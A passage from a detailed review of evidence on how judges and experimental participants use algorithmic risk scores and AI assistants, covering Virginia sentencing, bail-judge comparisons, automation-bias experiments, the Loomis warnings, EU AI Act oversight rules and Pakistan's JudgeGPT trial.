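| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
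| Sent to jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | −0.3% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

About 79 percent of eligible offenders had gone to jail or prison before the change, and the policy had no visible effect on that share, although it was meant to reduce it. This was mainly because judges also treated an unchecked box as advice. Sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores but rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest, even though the policy never recommended harsher sentences for anyone in this group.

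A separate score for sex offenders had the opposite purpose and could only raise the upper limit of the guideline range, yet sentences for rape became about 24 percent shorter after it was introduced. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made leniency easier to defend. Albright proposes that judges in Kentucky were protected from blame in the same way.

If the nonviolent score had given judges new information about risk, locking up more high scorers and fewer low scorers should have reduced reoffending. Reoffending did not detectably fall. One likely reason is that the score predicts little better than a coin flip, with an AUC of 0.58. A machine-learning model that the researchers built from more information reached only 0.59. The other likely reason is that the score counts youth heavily, and judges were reluctant to punish people for being young.

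### Who got a different sentence

Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult adds only nine. The *Online Appendix* compares the sentences of different groups, holding constant the score, the guideline sentence, the judge and a second forecast of reoffending:

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Young | 23% shorter |
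| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Courts have long treated young people as less to blame for their crimes. A judge who keeps a 20-year-old with a high score out of prison may accept the prediction but think prison is the wrong punishment, in which case the override isn't algorithm aversion. According to the working paper, the score still raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been about 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

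The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to justify. Higher predicted risk does not explain them, because the second forecast uses race as a predictor, but that forecast is too weak to rule out real differences in risk. The longer sentences also can't arise just because Black defendants come before harsher judges, as happens in the invented Kentucky example, because the comparison is between people sentenced by the same judge.

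In the working paper, judges diverted white defendants with high scores about 3 percentage points more often than Black defendants with similar scores. Among people recommended for diversion, the difference was not significant. The gap for high scores could be selective adherence, if judges found a high score more believable when the defendant was Black. But judges may have sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the score was introduced, and the statewide racial gap did not measurably change afterward. It did widen in the courts where the score seemed to matter most, with sentences for Black defendants rising by about 17 percent relative to those for white defendants.

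### What full compliance would have done

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The results depend on what diversion means. If nobody recommended for diversion had gone to jail or prison, the incarceration rate would have been 19 percentage points lower and sentences about 40 percent shorter. If those facing prison had instead spent 12 months in jail, the rate would have been 7 points lower and sentences 12 percent shorter.

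In a third version, people above the cutoff also get the average sentence for their score and guideline range, and incarceration rises by 5 points. The rise is probably an artifact of averaging. If half of a group gets probation and half gets two years, the average is one year, so the simulation incarcerates everyone in that group.

Fewer people in prison would probably have meant somewhat more crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the simulated increase in reoffending as slight, but they point out that the simulation assumes people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned some of them because of real dangers that the score missed, the increase would be larger. People just above the cutoff were also 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years, which suggests that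 incarceration prevented some crime. But that difference is suspiciously large, because they were only 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated.

Whether the overrides were mistakes therefore depends on how much extra crime one would accept to have fewer people in prison. Virginia's legislature wanted to imprison fewer nonviolent offenders, but a sentencing judge may also consider what punishment the offender deserves.

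### Comparing 62 bail judges with the algorithm

Bail decisions avoid much of this problem. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6 and recommends release, with or without check-ins, in about 84 percent of cases. The judge also sees information that the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's address, a full description of the charges and any warnings from a pretrial officer.

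A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release fewer people overall, or because she thinks it has misjudged who is risky. Only overrides of the second kind test how well she predicts risk. In their 2023 working paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who releases 70 percent of defendants, they compare her results with what would have happened if the court had released the 70 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order would do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

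Selective labels are again a problem, because the judge will have detained some of the people the algorithm would release. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so they all see similar defendants, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose that, among the 70 percent of defendants with the lowest scores, some judges release 80 percent, and 10 percent of those released get into trouble. Other judges release 90 percent of the same group, and 12 percent of those released get into trouble. If the trend continues in a straight line, releasing the whole group would bring the figure to 14 percent. A judge who releases 70 percent of all her defendants, 16 percent of whom get into trouble after release, is then doing 2 points worse than the algorithm.

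No judge releases every defendant, so the last step is an extrapolation. Without it, the researchers could say only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, because the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all have got into trouble if released. They got similar results when they extended the trend in several ways, and when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests.

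They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who got into trouble by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges as 62, so only about six did better than the algorithm.

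This result can be consistent with the Dane County trial, where the PSA alone was never clearly better than the judge. That trial tested the recommendations of a matrix stricter than the judge, while Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm set to the same release rate. A judge can predict less accurately than a score and still make better decisions than a matrix that is too strict.

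### What the better judges noticed

The two groups of judges had similar experience, politics and demographics. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who were similar in the recorded data. The difference seems to be in how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

To test this, the researchers trained a second model to imitate each group's decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, so the information they added from the rest of the file or the hearing must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made better decisions by applying their own usual rules consistently and ignoring everything else.

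According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were significantly less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. Pretrial officers noted aggravating factors in about 10 percent of cases, most often because they thought the defendant might harm someone. The weaker judges gave these warnings too little weight and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or be arrested. A judge might think otherwise because someone who lives elsewhere has an obvious place to go.

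After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in outcomes. In a survey about setting money bail, they said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

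Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which of the extra facts matter. That seems more promising than telling them to override less, which would also discourage the few whose overrides help. But the better group has about six judges, so some of these contrasts could easily be peculiar to them.

### Frequent overrides and automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They also find no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, and say this should ease fears of automation bias. They base this view mainly on the high rate of overrides, the null result in Dane County and the score's declining influence in Virginia.

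The first conclusion is reasonable for the tools studied so far, though some of the measured effects are larger than they suggest. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies with an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and call the reduction small, but that ratio would lower a 50 percent incarceration rate to 39 percent. The better reason to discount the result is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

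The second conclusion does not follow from a high override rate, because the rate doesn't show whether judges checked the advice they followed. Suppose a judge receives 100 recommendations for diversion, and in ten of them the file plainly contradicts the score. One judge reads every file and rejects those ten, plus 46 others because she thinks the crimes deserve prison. Another rejects 56 without regard to the files, and so follows four or five of the ten bad recommendations. Both have the same override rate as Virginia's judges.

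The bail study gives some reason to worry about the second kind of judge. If most judges do no better than random when they override the algorithm, they can't tell when it is wrong, and they probably can't tell when it is safe to follow. But the study can't detect automation bias directly. When the algorithm recommends releasing someone dangerous and the judge agrees, the mistake counts equally against both, so it cancels out when the two are compared. The study also has no decisions made without the algorithm, so it can't show whether the judge would have caught the mistake alone.

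Some evidence suggests that judges give the recommendation itself too much weight. In Virginia, people with nearly identical scores received quite different sentences depending on which side of the cutoff they fell. In the bail study, too, release rates dropped sharply where the recommendation changed from release to detention. A one-point difference in score reflects very little difference in risk, so risk alone can't justify such a jump. McLaughlin and Spiess predict this kind of overreaction when decision-makers feel they have something to lose by departing from advice, and they propose that algorithms sometimes withhold their recommendations. A judge might also respect the cutoff because the legislature asked for one, and so be deferring to the law more than to a computer.

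Judges may also override risk tools more often than other officials would. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a law article, reports that US immigration officers almost never overrode a risk tool's recommendation to detain, and suggests that they may have had less freedom to disagree. The override rates in Virginia may therefore partly reflect judges' independence.

### Why the Virginia score lost influence

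The difference in sentences at Virginia's cutoff was largest in the first two years. It shrank when the researchers moved their two-year window forward by a year, and in most later periods they could not distinguish it from zero. Judges also diverted a smaller share of the people recommended for diversion over time, down from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017.

Changes in the tool may explain part of the second decline. The commission raised the cutoff slightly in 2004 and revised the score in 2013. By 2016, 46 percent of eligible offenders counted as low risk, according to *Judging Risk*, although the commission had originally aimed for the lowest 25 percent. If the low-risk group now included riskier people, judges could reject more recommendations without changing their minds about anyone. This explanation is less likely for the early drop at the cutoff, because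 the 2004 change affected few defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have tried the score and found it unhelpful. That conclusion would be reasonable, since the score is a weak predictor. But judges could hardly have reached it from results so soon, because reoffending takes months or years to show up in court. They also see only the mistakes that leniency causes, so even a good tool could come to look bad.

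Algorithm aversion fits the decline less well, because a judge who distrusts computed scores should ignore them from the start. Some Virginia judges apparently did. In a statewide survey, 38 percent said they relied primarily on their experience, and one judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." Other research suggests that judges also resist scores for reasons besides accuracy. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines judges' concern that a misleading score could damage their legitimacy, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes an interview study that stresses the influence of the organizations judges work in.

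The simplest explanation for such an early drop is that judges returned to habit. Training and novelty would have drawn their attention to the checkbox at first, but the guideline sentence appeared above it in every case, and judges had been using the guidelines since the 1980s. Kentucky's release rates also fell back within a couple of years.

Judges might still have realized quickly, just from reading files, that the score told them little they didn't already know. Virginia could have tested this by giving a refresher course to a random half of its judges. The course should have led judges to use the score again if they had slipped back into old habits, but made little difference if they had decided the score was useless.

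## Experiments on simulated cases, and the safeguards they test

Court records from Virginia and from the big-city bail study could not show whether judges followed recommendations that the case file contradicted. Experimenters can test this with simulated cases, though most participants are lay people and their answers don't affect real defendants. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that lay participants only make predictions, whereas experts make decisions, but argues that the participants' behavior can still reveal general patterns.

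### How far advice moves lay people

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, to predict whether each of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. Participants read each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record and made a prediction. They then saw a computer's prediction and a note that the program was right about 68 percent of defendants, and could change their answer. The researchers had built the program to perform about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that many American courts use.

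Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 percent. This figure understates the effect of the advice, because participants agreed with the program in 72 percent of cases before seeing its answer. The advice reduced the remaining 1,458 disagreements by a net 290, or about a fifth. The Dane County commissioner deferred in about the same share of cases.

Accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 61.6 percent. There were two possible answers, so every change either corrected a mistake or created one. The gain implies roughly 230 corrections and 160 new mistakes. Someone who always followed the program would have been right in 68 percent of cases.

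Predictions of a new crime influenced participants more than predictions of no new crime, if influence is measured by the percentage fall in disagreement. Disagreement with predictions of a new crime fell by 26 percent (from 309 cases to 229), while disagreement with predictions of no new crime fell by 18 percent (from 1,149 to 939). Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude instead that people responded more to predictions of no new crime. Twice as many changes did go in the lenient direction (260 against 130), but participants had initially disagreed with far more of the lenient predictions, so there were more answers to change.

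In two follow-up studies, the researchers tried to make people use the program's advice better. Neither telling participants after each case what the defendant had done nor paying them for correct predictions made a detectable difference, but paying them to agree with the program did. Each version had only 20 participants, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result fits the idea that judges follow advice more when they expect to suffer for departing from it.

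Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, also with people recruited online, produced similar accuracy results. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who did not, but significantly worse than the score alone. The score also made participants less likely to wrongly predict trouble, for both Black and white defendants. However, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants agreed more readily with a high score when the defendant was Black and with a low score when the defendant was white.

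### Advice that matches a stereotype

This pattern is called selective adherence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it and for automation bias in the Netherlands. Their participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted the prediction.

In the first experiment, with 605 Dutch citizens, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second, with 904 citizens, also varied the teacher's ethnic background and had the same result. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

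Alon-Barkat and Busuioc took the first result as evidence against automation bias. People did not defer more when the adviser was called an algorithm, but they may have given too much weight to both advisers, so the result doesn't show that they resisted bad advice. The Greek teachers who checked a colleague's wrong mark also left much of the error in place.

A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm that discriminated. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may already have behaved differently from other citizens before the scandal.

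Even an unbiased risk score would lead to unequal decisions in court if judges believed high scores more readily for one group than for another.

### Advice that reviewers can check

In a newer experiment, people benefited much more from AI assistance. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded to the lawsuit, and in this court only 6 percent of people sued over debts respond. Without a response, court staff have to find any flaws in the plaintiff's case themselves, in about four minutes per file.

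The researchers audited 188 cases in which companies that buy unpaid debts had won a default judgment. Four percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late. Another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent had errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before winning.

The researchers used GPT-4.1, a language model, to build an assistant that checks each file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, the assistant gives a recommendation and a short explanation with quotations from the file. The reviewer can open each quotation and see it highlighted on the original page. Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 real files each, with up to ten minutes per file. Half of the students, chosen at random, had the assistant.

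Students with the assistant were right about the average requirement 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26 percent less time. The researchers judged them against the majority view of three trained law students who had examined each file independently. This is how each group did on different kinds of defect:

| Kind of defect | Defects caught, without / with assistant | Sound cases accepted, without / with assistant |
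|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment (11 reviews) | 73% / 82% | 82% / 91% |
| Should reduce the amount (18 reviews) | 61% / 94% | 93% / 91% |
| Plaintiff should correct the papers (44 reviews) | 86% / 89% | 69% / 82% |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The improvement in the most serious category, from 73 to 82 percent, means one more defect caught out of 11. Unaided students were also much stricter than the court. It had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests on these grounds, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. An assistant might therefore help real court staff in a different way, by leading them to reject more requests.

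The experiment also properly tests automation bias. When the assistant was wrong, the students who used it usually noticed, but they did slightly worse on those questions than students working without it. Some of them must therefore have got questions wrong that they would have got right on their own. As in the flight simulator, the benefit of correct advice outweighed this harm.

On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. The differences were not statistically significant, but in the other studies, people who worked with a machine that was more accurate than them usually did worse than the machine alone. The likely reason is that these students could check the assistant's answers in a way that a judge can't check a risk score. If the assistant gave December 4, 2022 as the date of the last payment, a student could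 open the cited page and look.

Worledge and colleagues did not test a version without quotations, so they can't show how much the quotations helped. They cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut reading time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Judges who want help with long documents may do better with a tool that highlights important passages than with one that only summarizes.

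Checking also takes time. The students had more than twice as long per file as court staff do, and someone with four minutes might open fewer of the cited pages. When the researchers varied the defendants' names to suggest different races and genders, the assistant's accuracy barely changed. That is reassuring about the assistant, but it doesn't show whether reviewers would follow its advice equally for every defendant.

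### Deciding before seeing the advice

One proposed safeguard is to make people commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. Agudo and colleagues tested it in two experiments modeled loosely on RisCanvi, a tool that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. In such systems, an official usually sees the rating first and then confirms or changes it.

The first experiment had 150 participants in Spain. Each read about three crimes, with seven witness statements per case that pointed toward either guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave ratings that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The other half did the same two steps in reverse order.

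These are the answers in the third case, where the AI was wrong:

| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment: right | 66% | 37% |
| Response to the AI's rating: right | 43% | 34% |
| Response to the AI's rating: "medium" | 43% | 46% |
| Response to the AI's rating: same as the AI | 14% | 20% |

The first row compares people who had not yet seen the AI's mistake (left column) with people who had (right column), so it shows that wrong advice does harm, not that judging first protects people from it. Once the first group saw the wrong rating, their accuracy fell from 66 to 43 percent, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34 percent.

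Agudo and colleagues counted people as compliant only if their final rating matched the AI's, and few were. Many more chose "medium," although the witness statements pointed clearly one way. Some of them may have been unsure anyway, since a third of the first group had been wrong before seeing the AI's rating. Others seem to have compromised between the statements and the AI. A bail judge could compromise in the same way by requiring a small cash payment from someone she would otherwise have released without one. A count of overrides would then make her look independent, although the AI had influenced her decision.

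Correct advice helped in this experiment. Of those who saw the AI's advice first, 63 percent judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who judged without it. So a court that hides the advice until the end might lose some of its benefit, unless people update their answers properly when they see it.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers, clearer witness statements and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. Participants now gave their own judgment on a scale from 0 (probably innocent) to 100 (probably guilty). Seeing a wrong rating before answering moved their judgments about ten points toward it, even though the evidence was plain. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating answered 18 on average, while those who had seen it answered 28. When the statements pointed to guilt and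 the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71.

Once again, judging first did not protect people's later answers. When they could see the AI's rating, 31 percent of those who had judged first got all three of these cases right, compared with 30 percent of those who had not. This time, correct advice made no significant difference to people's own judgments.

Other experiments are more favorable to judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe a second 2019 study by Green and Chen, in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested again. People who made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's estimate and then revised theirs were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it. That study measured accuracy across good and bad advice together, while Agudo and colleagues found that judging first gave no protection specifically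 when the advice was wrong. Judging first may help people combine two reasonable estimates without helping them resist a bad one.

Making a provisional decision before seeing the tool's output adds more work with some tools than with others. For a judge who already reads the whole file, writing down a decision before opening the risk score is little extra work. But the Los Angeles assistant saves time by finding the relevant passages, and most of that saving would disappear if reviewers had to search the file themselves first.

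Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, the AI should then give a second opinion, and another person or a committee should settle any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement, but under it the first judge would at least not have to choose between her own answer and the AI's.

A court could also show advice only when it seems likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested this with pretrial cases. The system first asked people for their own estimate of a defendant's risk, then used that estimate to decide whether to advise them. People did better this way than when they received advice in every case. The method needs many past human decisions to learn from, and a judge might infer something from not receiving advice.

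### The Loomis warning

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin chose a simpler safeguard in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence from a judge who referred to his high COMPAS scores at the hearing. He argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the company that sells COMPAS keeps its method secret. The court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence.

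The court also required a written warning in every presentence report that includes a COMPAS score. It has to tell the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors;
- the score describes groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's own population;
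- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, with 878 lay Americans who had jury experience. The participants judged 50 past cases for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend and how confident they felt, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also didn't make participants better at identifying who had reoffended.

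Estimates can easily change without changing decisions. If someone would detain anyone with a risk above 50 percent, and a warning lowers their estimate from 70 to 60 percent, the defendant stays in jail either way.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača tried several ways of making the warnings stronger. Plainer language made no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the machine was. The warnings also did not change bail decisions when participants saw the machine's prediction before deciding for themselves. This matters because people who have already committed to an answer may ignore both the advice and the warning.

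Finally, the researchers combined striking graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. People then followed the advice less, but they rejected it more often when it was closer to the truth. The warning made them more suspicious but no better at recognizing mistakes.

Every item on Wisconsin's list of warnings applies to every COMPAS score, so the list gives a judge no reason to doubt one defendant's score more than another's. By contrast, the colored lights that helped physicians changed with each recommendation. The experiment's participants were lay people deciding on bail, whereas *Loomis* covers judges passing sentence. A judge may understand the warning better, but will also see it so often that it becomes easy to skip.

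### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name and describes as the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

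The Act counts a system as high-risk if it is meant to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Software for purely administrative tasks, such as scheduling, does not count. Under the 2024 text, these duties would begin to apply to courts on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

The evidence that awareness reduces automation bias is weak. In the flight simulator, explaining the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and the physicians in Pakistan scored lower when given flawed advice, despite their training. The *Loomis* warnings also had little effect on decisions. The Dutch civil servants are the most encouraging example, if the benefits scandal is what made them careful, but a training session would affect people far less than a national scandal.

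It also matters whether officials can override the machine's rating, and how easily. Officials who use RisCanvi disagree with its rating only 3.2 percent of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. Changing a rating requires a second person's approval, while confirming it does not, so accepting the machine's rating is easier. The same sources report that only 18 percent of prisoners rated high-risk went on to reoffend. That doesn't prove that officials should have disagreed more often, because most of the other ratings may have been right.

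Requiring extra approval does not always stop people from catching errors, though. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff at an American child abuse hotline whose software sometimes displayed miscalculated risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, which gave them some way of noticing that a score looked wrong. The article also cites evidence that accountability to other people reduces automation bias, as some of the experiments with pilots and students suggest.

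These results suggest that Article 14's requirements that people be able to understand and override a system will help most when those people have independent evidence and time to read it. A court could meet the awareness requirement with a slide presentation, but it would learn more about how well its judges oversee the system by measuring how often they catch wrong advice.

### Public views of human review

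Public pressure may not lead courts to do this. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, who rated the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Depending on the version, the decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

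People considered an algorithm deciding alone less fair than a human judge. Adding a human reviewer removed this difference, even when the reviewer barely scrutinized the recommendation. The researchers compared a brief review with a thorough one, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the Dutch law journal NJB's notice of a talk on an earlier version of the work.

Human review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In the earlier version, Black participants also saw a smaller difference between human and algorithmic courts to begin with. The result for the whole sample therefore doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the people a biased score would be most likely to harm.

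The participants may reasonably value having a person who is answerable for the decision, even if that person rarely changes it. But automation bias is most likely to go unnoticed in a brief review, because the reviewer has little time to find evidence against the recommendation. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing," in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Public approval is therefore no evidence that a judge has really reviewed the advice. A court could test this by giving its judges practice files with errors planted in the recommendations and counting how many errors they catch.

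## Judges taking up generative AI: Pakistan's trial and the US federal courts

The judges in Kentucky and Virginia received a risk level or a checked box whether they wanted one or not. Judges choose whether to open a chatbot, so automation bias can arise only after they adopt it. In the largest experiment on adoption by judges, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) gave trial judges in Pakistan a chatbot, taught most of them how to use it, and tracked their use, their courts' caseloads and their written opinions.

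### A chatbot for trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 22 in the European Union. Its trial courts hold about 82 percent of the country's 2.26 million pending cases. The 1,559 judges in the experiment came from 118 district courts and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. All had volunteered for a course at the Federal Judicial Academy. At the start, only about a quarter said they were familiar with language models such as ChatGPT.

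The chatbot, JudgeGPT, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the program searches 128,292 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes by keyword and sends the ten best-matching passages to the model along with the question. Footnotes in the answer open those passages, so a judge can check a citation quickly, much as the law students in Los Angeles could open the page behind each quotation. But the footnotes lead only to legal sources and don't help a judge check what the answer says about the facts of the case.

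The experiment had three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a targeted course on how to use it.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges received the general course without JudgeGPT.

Both courses ran for three weeks and included six evening lectures, homework and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practiced research, summarizing and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its output for invented citations. The general course covered search tools, machine learning and the biases of AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

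### How much the judges used it

This is how much more the judges with JudgeGPT used it than the judges without access:

| Group | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with the targeted course | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT with the general course | 10 | 25 |

Most of the first group had their accounts for longer, which inflates the difference, but it remains large over equal periods. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who took the targeted course had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts on average, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for the others. Some of this use was homework, because the targeted course had five assignments that required AI. Homework can't explain the whole gap, though, because it kept widening long after the three-week course ended.

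The comparison is also less random than it seems. The article describes a single random assignment to three groups, but an earlier analysis plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), describes two random assignments. In February 2024, the researchers randomly chose whether each of the first 979 volunteers would get JudgeGPT and the targeted course immediately or in September. Only the 580 judges who signed up later could end up in any of the three groups, and 218 of them got JudgeGPT with the targeted course. On average, the early volunteers used online legal resources more than the later ones and felt more confident about their legal research.

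This matters for the judges' reports of their own AI use. In the group without JudgeGPT, 55 percent said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, presumably with other chatbots. The figure was 13 percentage points higher among all judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted course. But the difference was only about 8 points among the 218 late volunteers, and about 7 points among judges with JudgeGPT and the general course. Neither of these smaller differences was statistically significant.

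The article does not break down logins in the same way, but early enthusiasm alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 212 prompts to 25. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the targeted course increased use of JudgeGPT, but much weaker evidence that it increased judges' use of AI in general.

Use of JudgeGPT also fell over time. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 account holders (52 percent) logged in at least once. In May 2026, 234 of 1,531 (15 percent) did. Some judges may have gone back to their old ways of working, as judges in Kentucky and Virginia seem to have done. Others may have moved to newer chatbots, which by then were much more capable than GPT-4.

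### Inertia or the cost of learning

Judges who took the general course had a free account but rarely used it. This may reflect status quo bias, but a judge who doesn't know what to ask a chatbot could also reasonably decide that learning isn't worth the time. The increase in use among judges who took the targeted course fits either explanation, because the course made learning easier and also gave them three weeks of practice, which could have started a new habit.

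When asked whether they supported using generative AI in their work, both groups with JudgeGPT scored about 0.2 points higher on a four-point scale than the group without it. Judges who took the general course thus approved of AI about as much as those who took the targeted course, but used JudgeGPT far less, so disapproval does not explain the low use. People who approve of a tool but don't use it may be keeping to old habits, or they may like the idea without knowing what to do with it.

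In the group with the targeted course, judges under the median age of 43 logged in 89 extra times, and older judges logged in 71 extra times. If old habits were the main obstacle, older judges should have resisted more, because they have had longer to form them. But the difference in logins is modest, and older judges may also find new software harder to learn.

A better test would be to teach all the judges to use JudgeGPT, then set it to open automatically on the computers of a randomly chosen half. Both halves would know equally well how to use it, so a lasting difference in use would suggest inertia. The test would still miss the judges most attached to their old methods if they never volunteer for a course on technology.

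### More cases resolved

The researchers had annual totals of resolved cases for each district court, but not for each judge. They therefore compared districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted course in March 2024. Their main estimate for that year is:

extra cases resolved = 9,239 × share of judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted course

In the median district, the share was about 20 percent. This gives 1,848 extra cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the 29,200 that the average district resolved. Judges with JudgeGPT did not report working longer hours.

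The lottery determined which of the early volunteers got JudgeGPT first, but not how many judges in a district volunteered. A court where many judges sign up for evening classes on AI may be improving for other reasons. Mehmood and colleagues adjusted for the number of judges and vacant posts, but not for the number of volunteers. They found no significant differences between districts with high and low shares before the experiment. However, these courts resolved 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. Even slightly uneven growth between districts could produce a gap of 6 percent.

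The estimate also looks too large for the amount of use. The researchers' conversion implies that each judge with JudgeGPT and the targeted course resolved 38.5 more cases a month, on top of a usual 115. From April to August 2024, when almost all the accounts belonged to the first group, users sent about 21 prompts per account per month, which would mean nearly two extra cases for every prompt. The course may have taught judges to work faster in other ways, but the chatbot alone can hardly have had such a large effect. There may also be an error in the table or the data, because one appendix table lists a maximum of 48 for the share of judges, and a share cannot exceed 1.

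### Appeals and the quality of opinions

If judges resolve more cases by accepting whatever a chatbot writes, their rulings may get worse. Mehmood and colleagues checked for this by counting appeals to other judges within the trial courts, which averaged about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. At the median share, appeals fell by an estimated 0.17 per 1,000, which is less than 1 percent of the average and could be due to chance.

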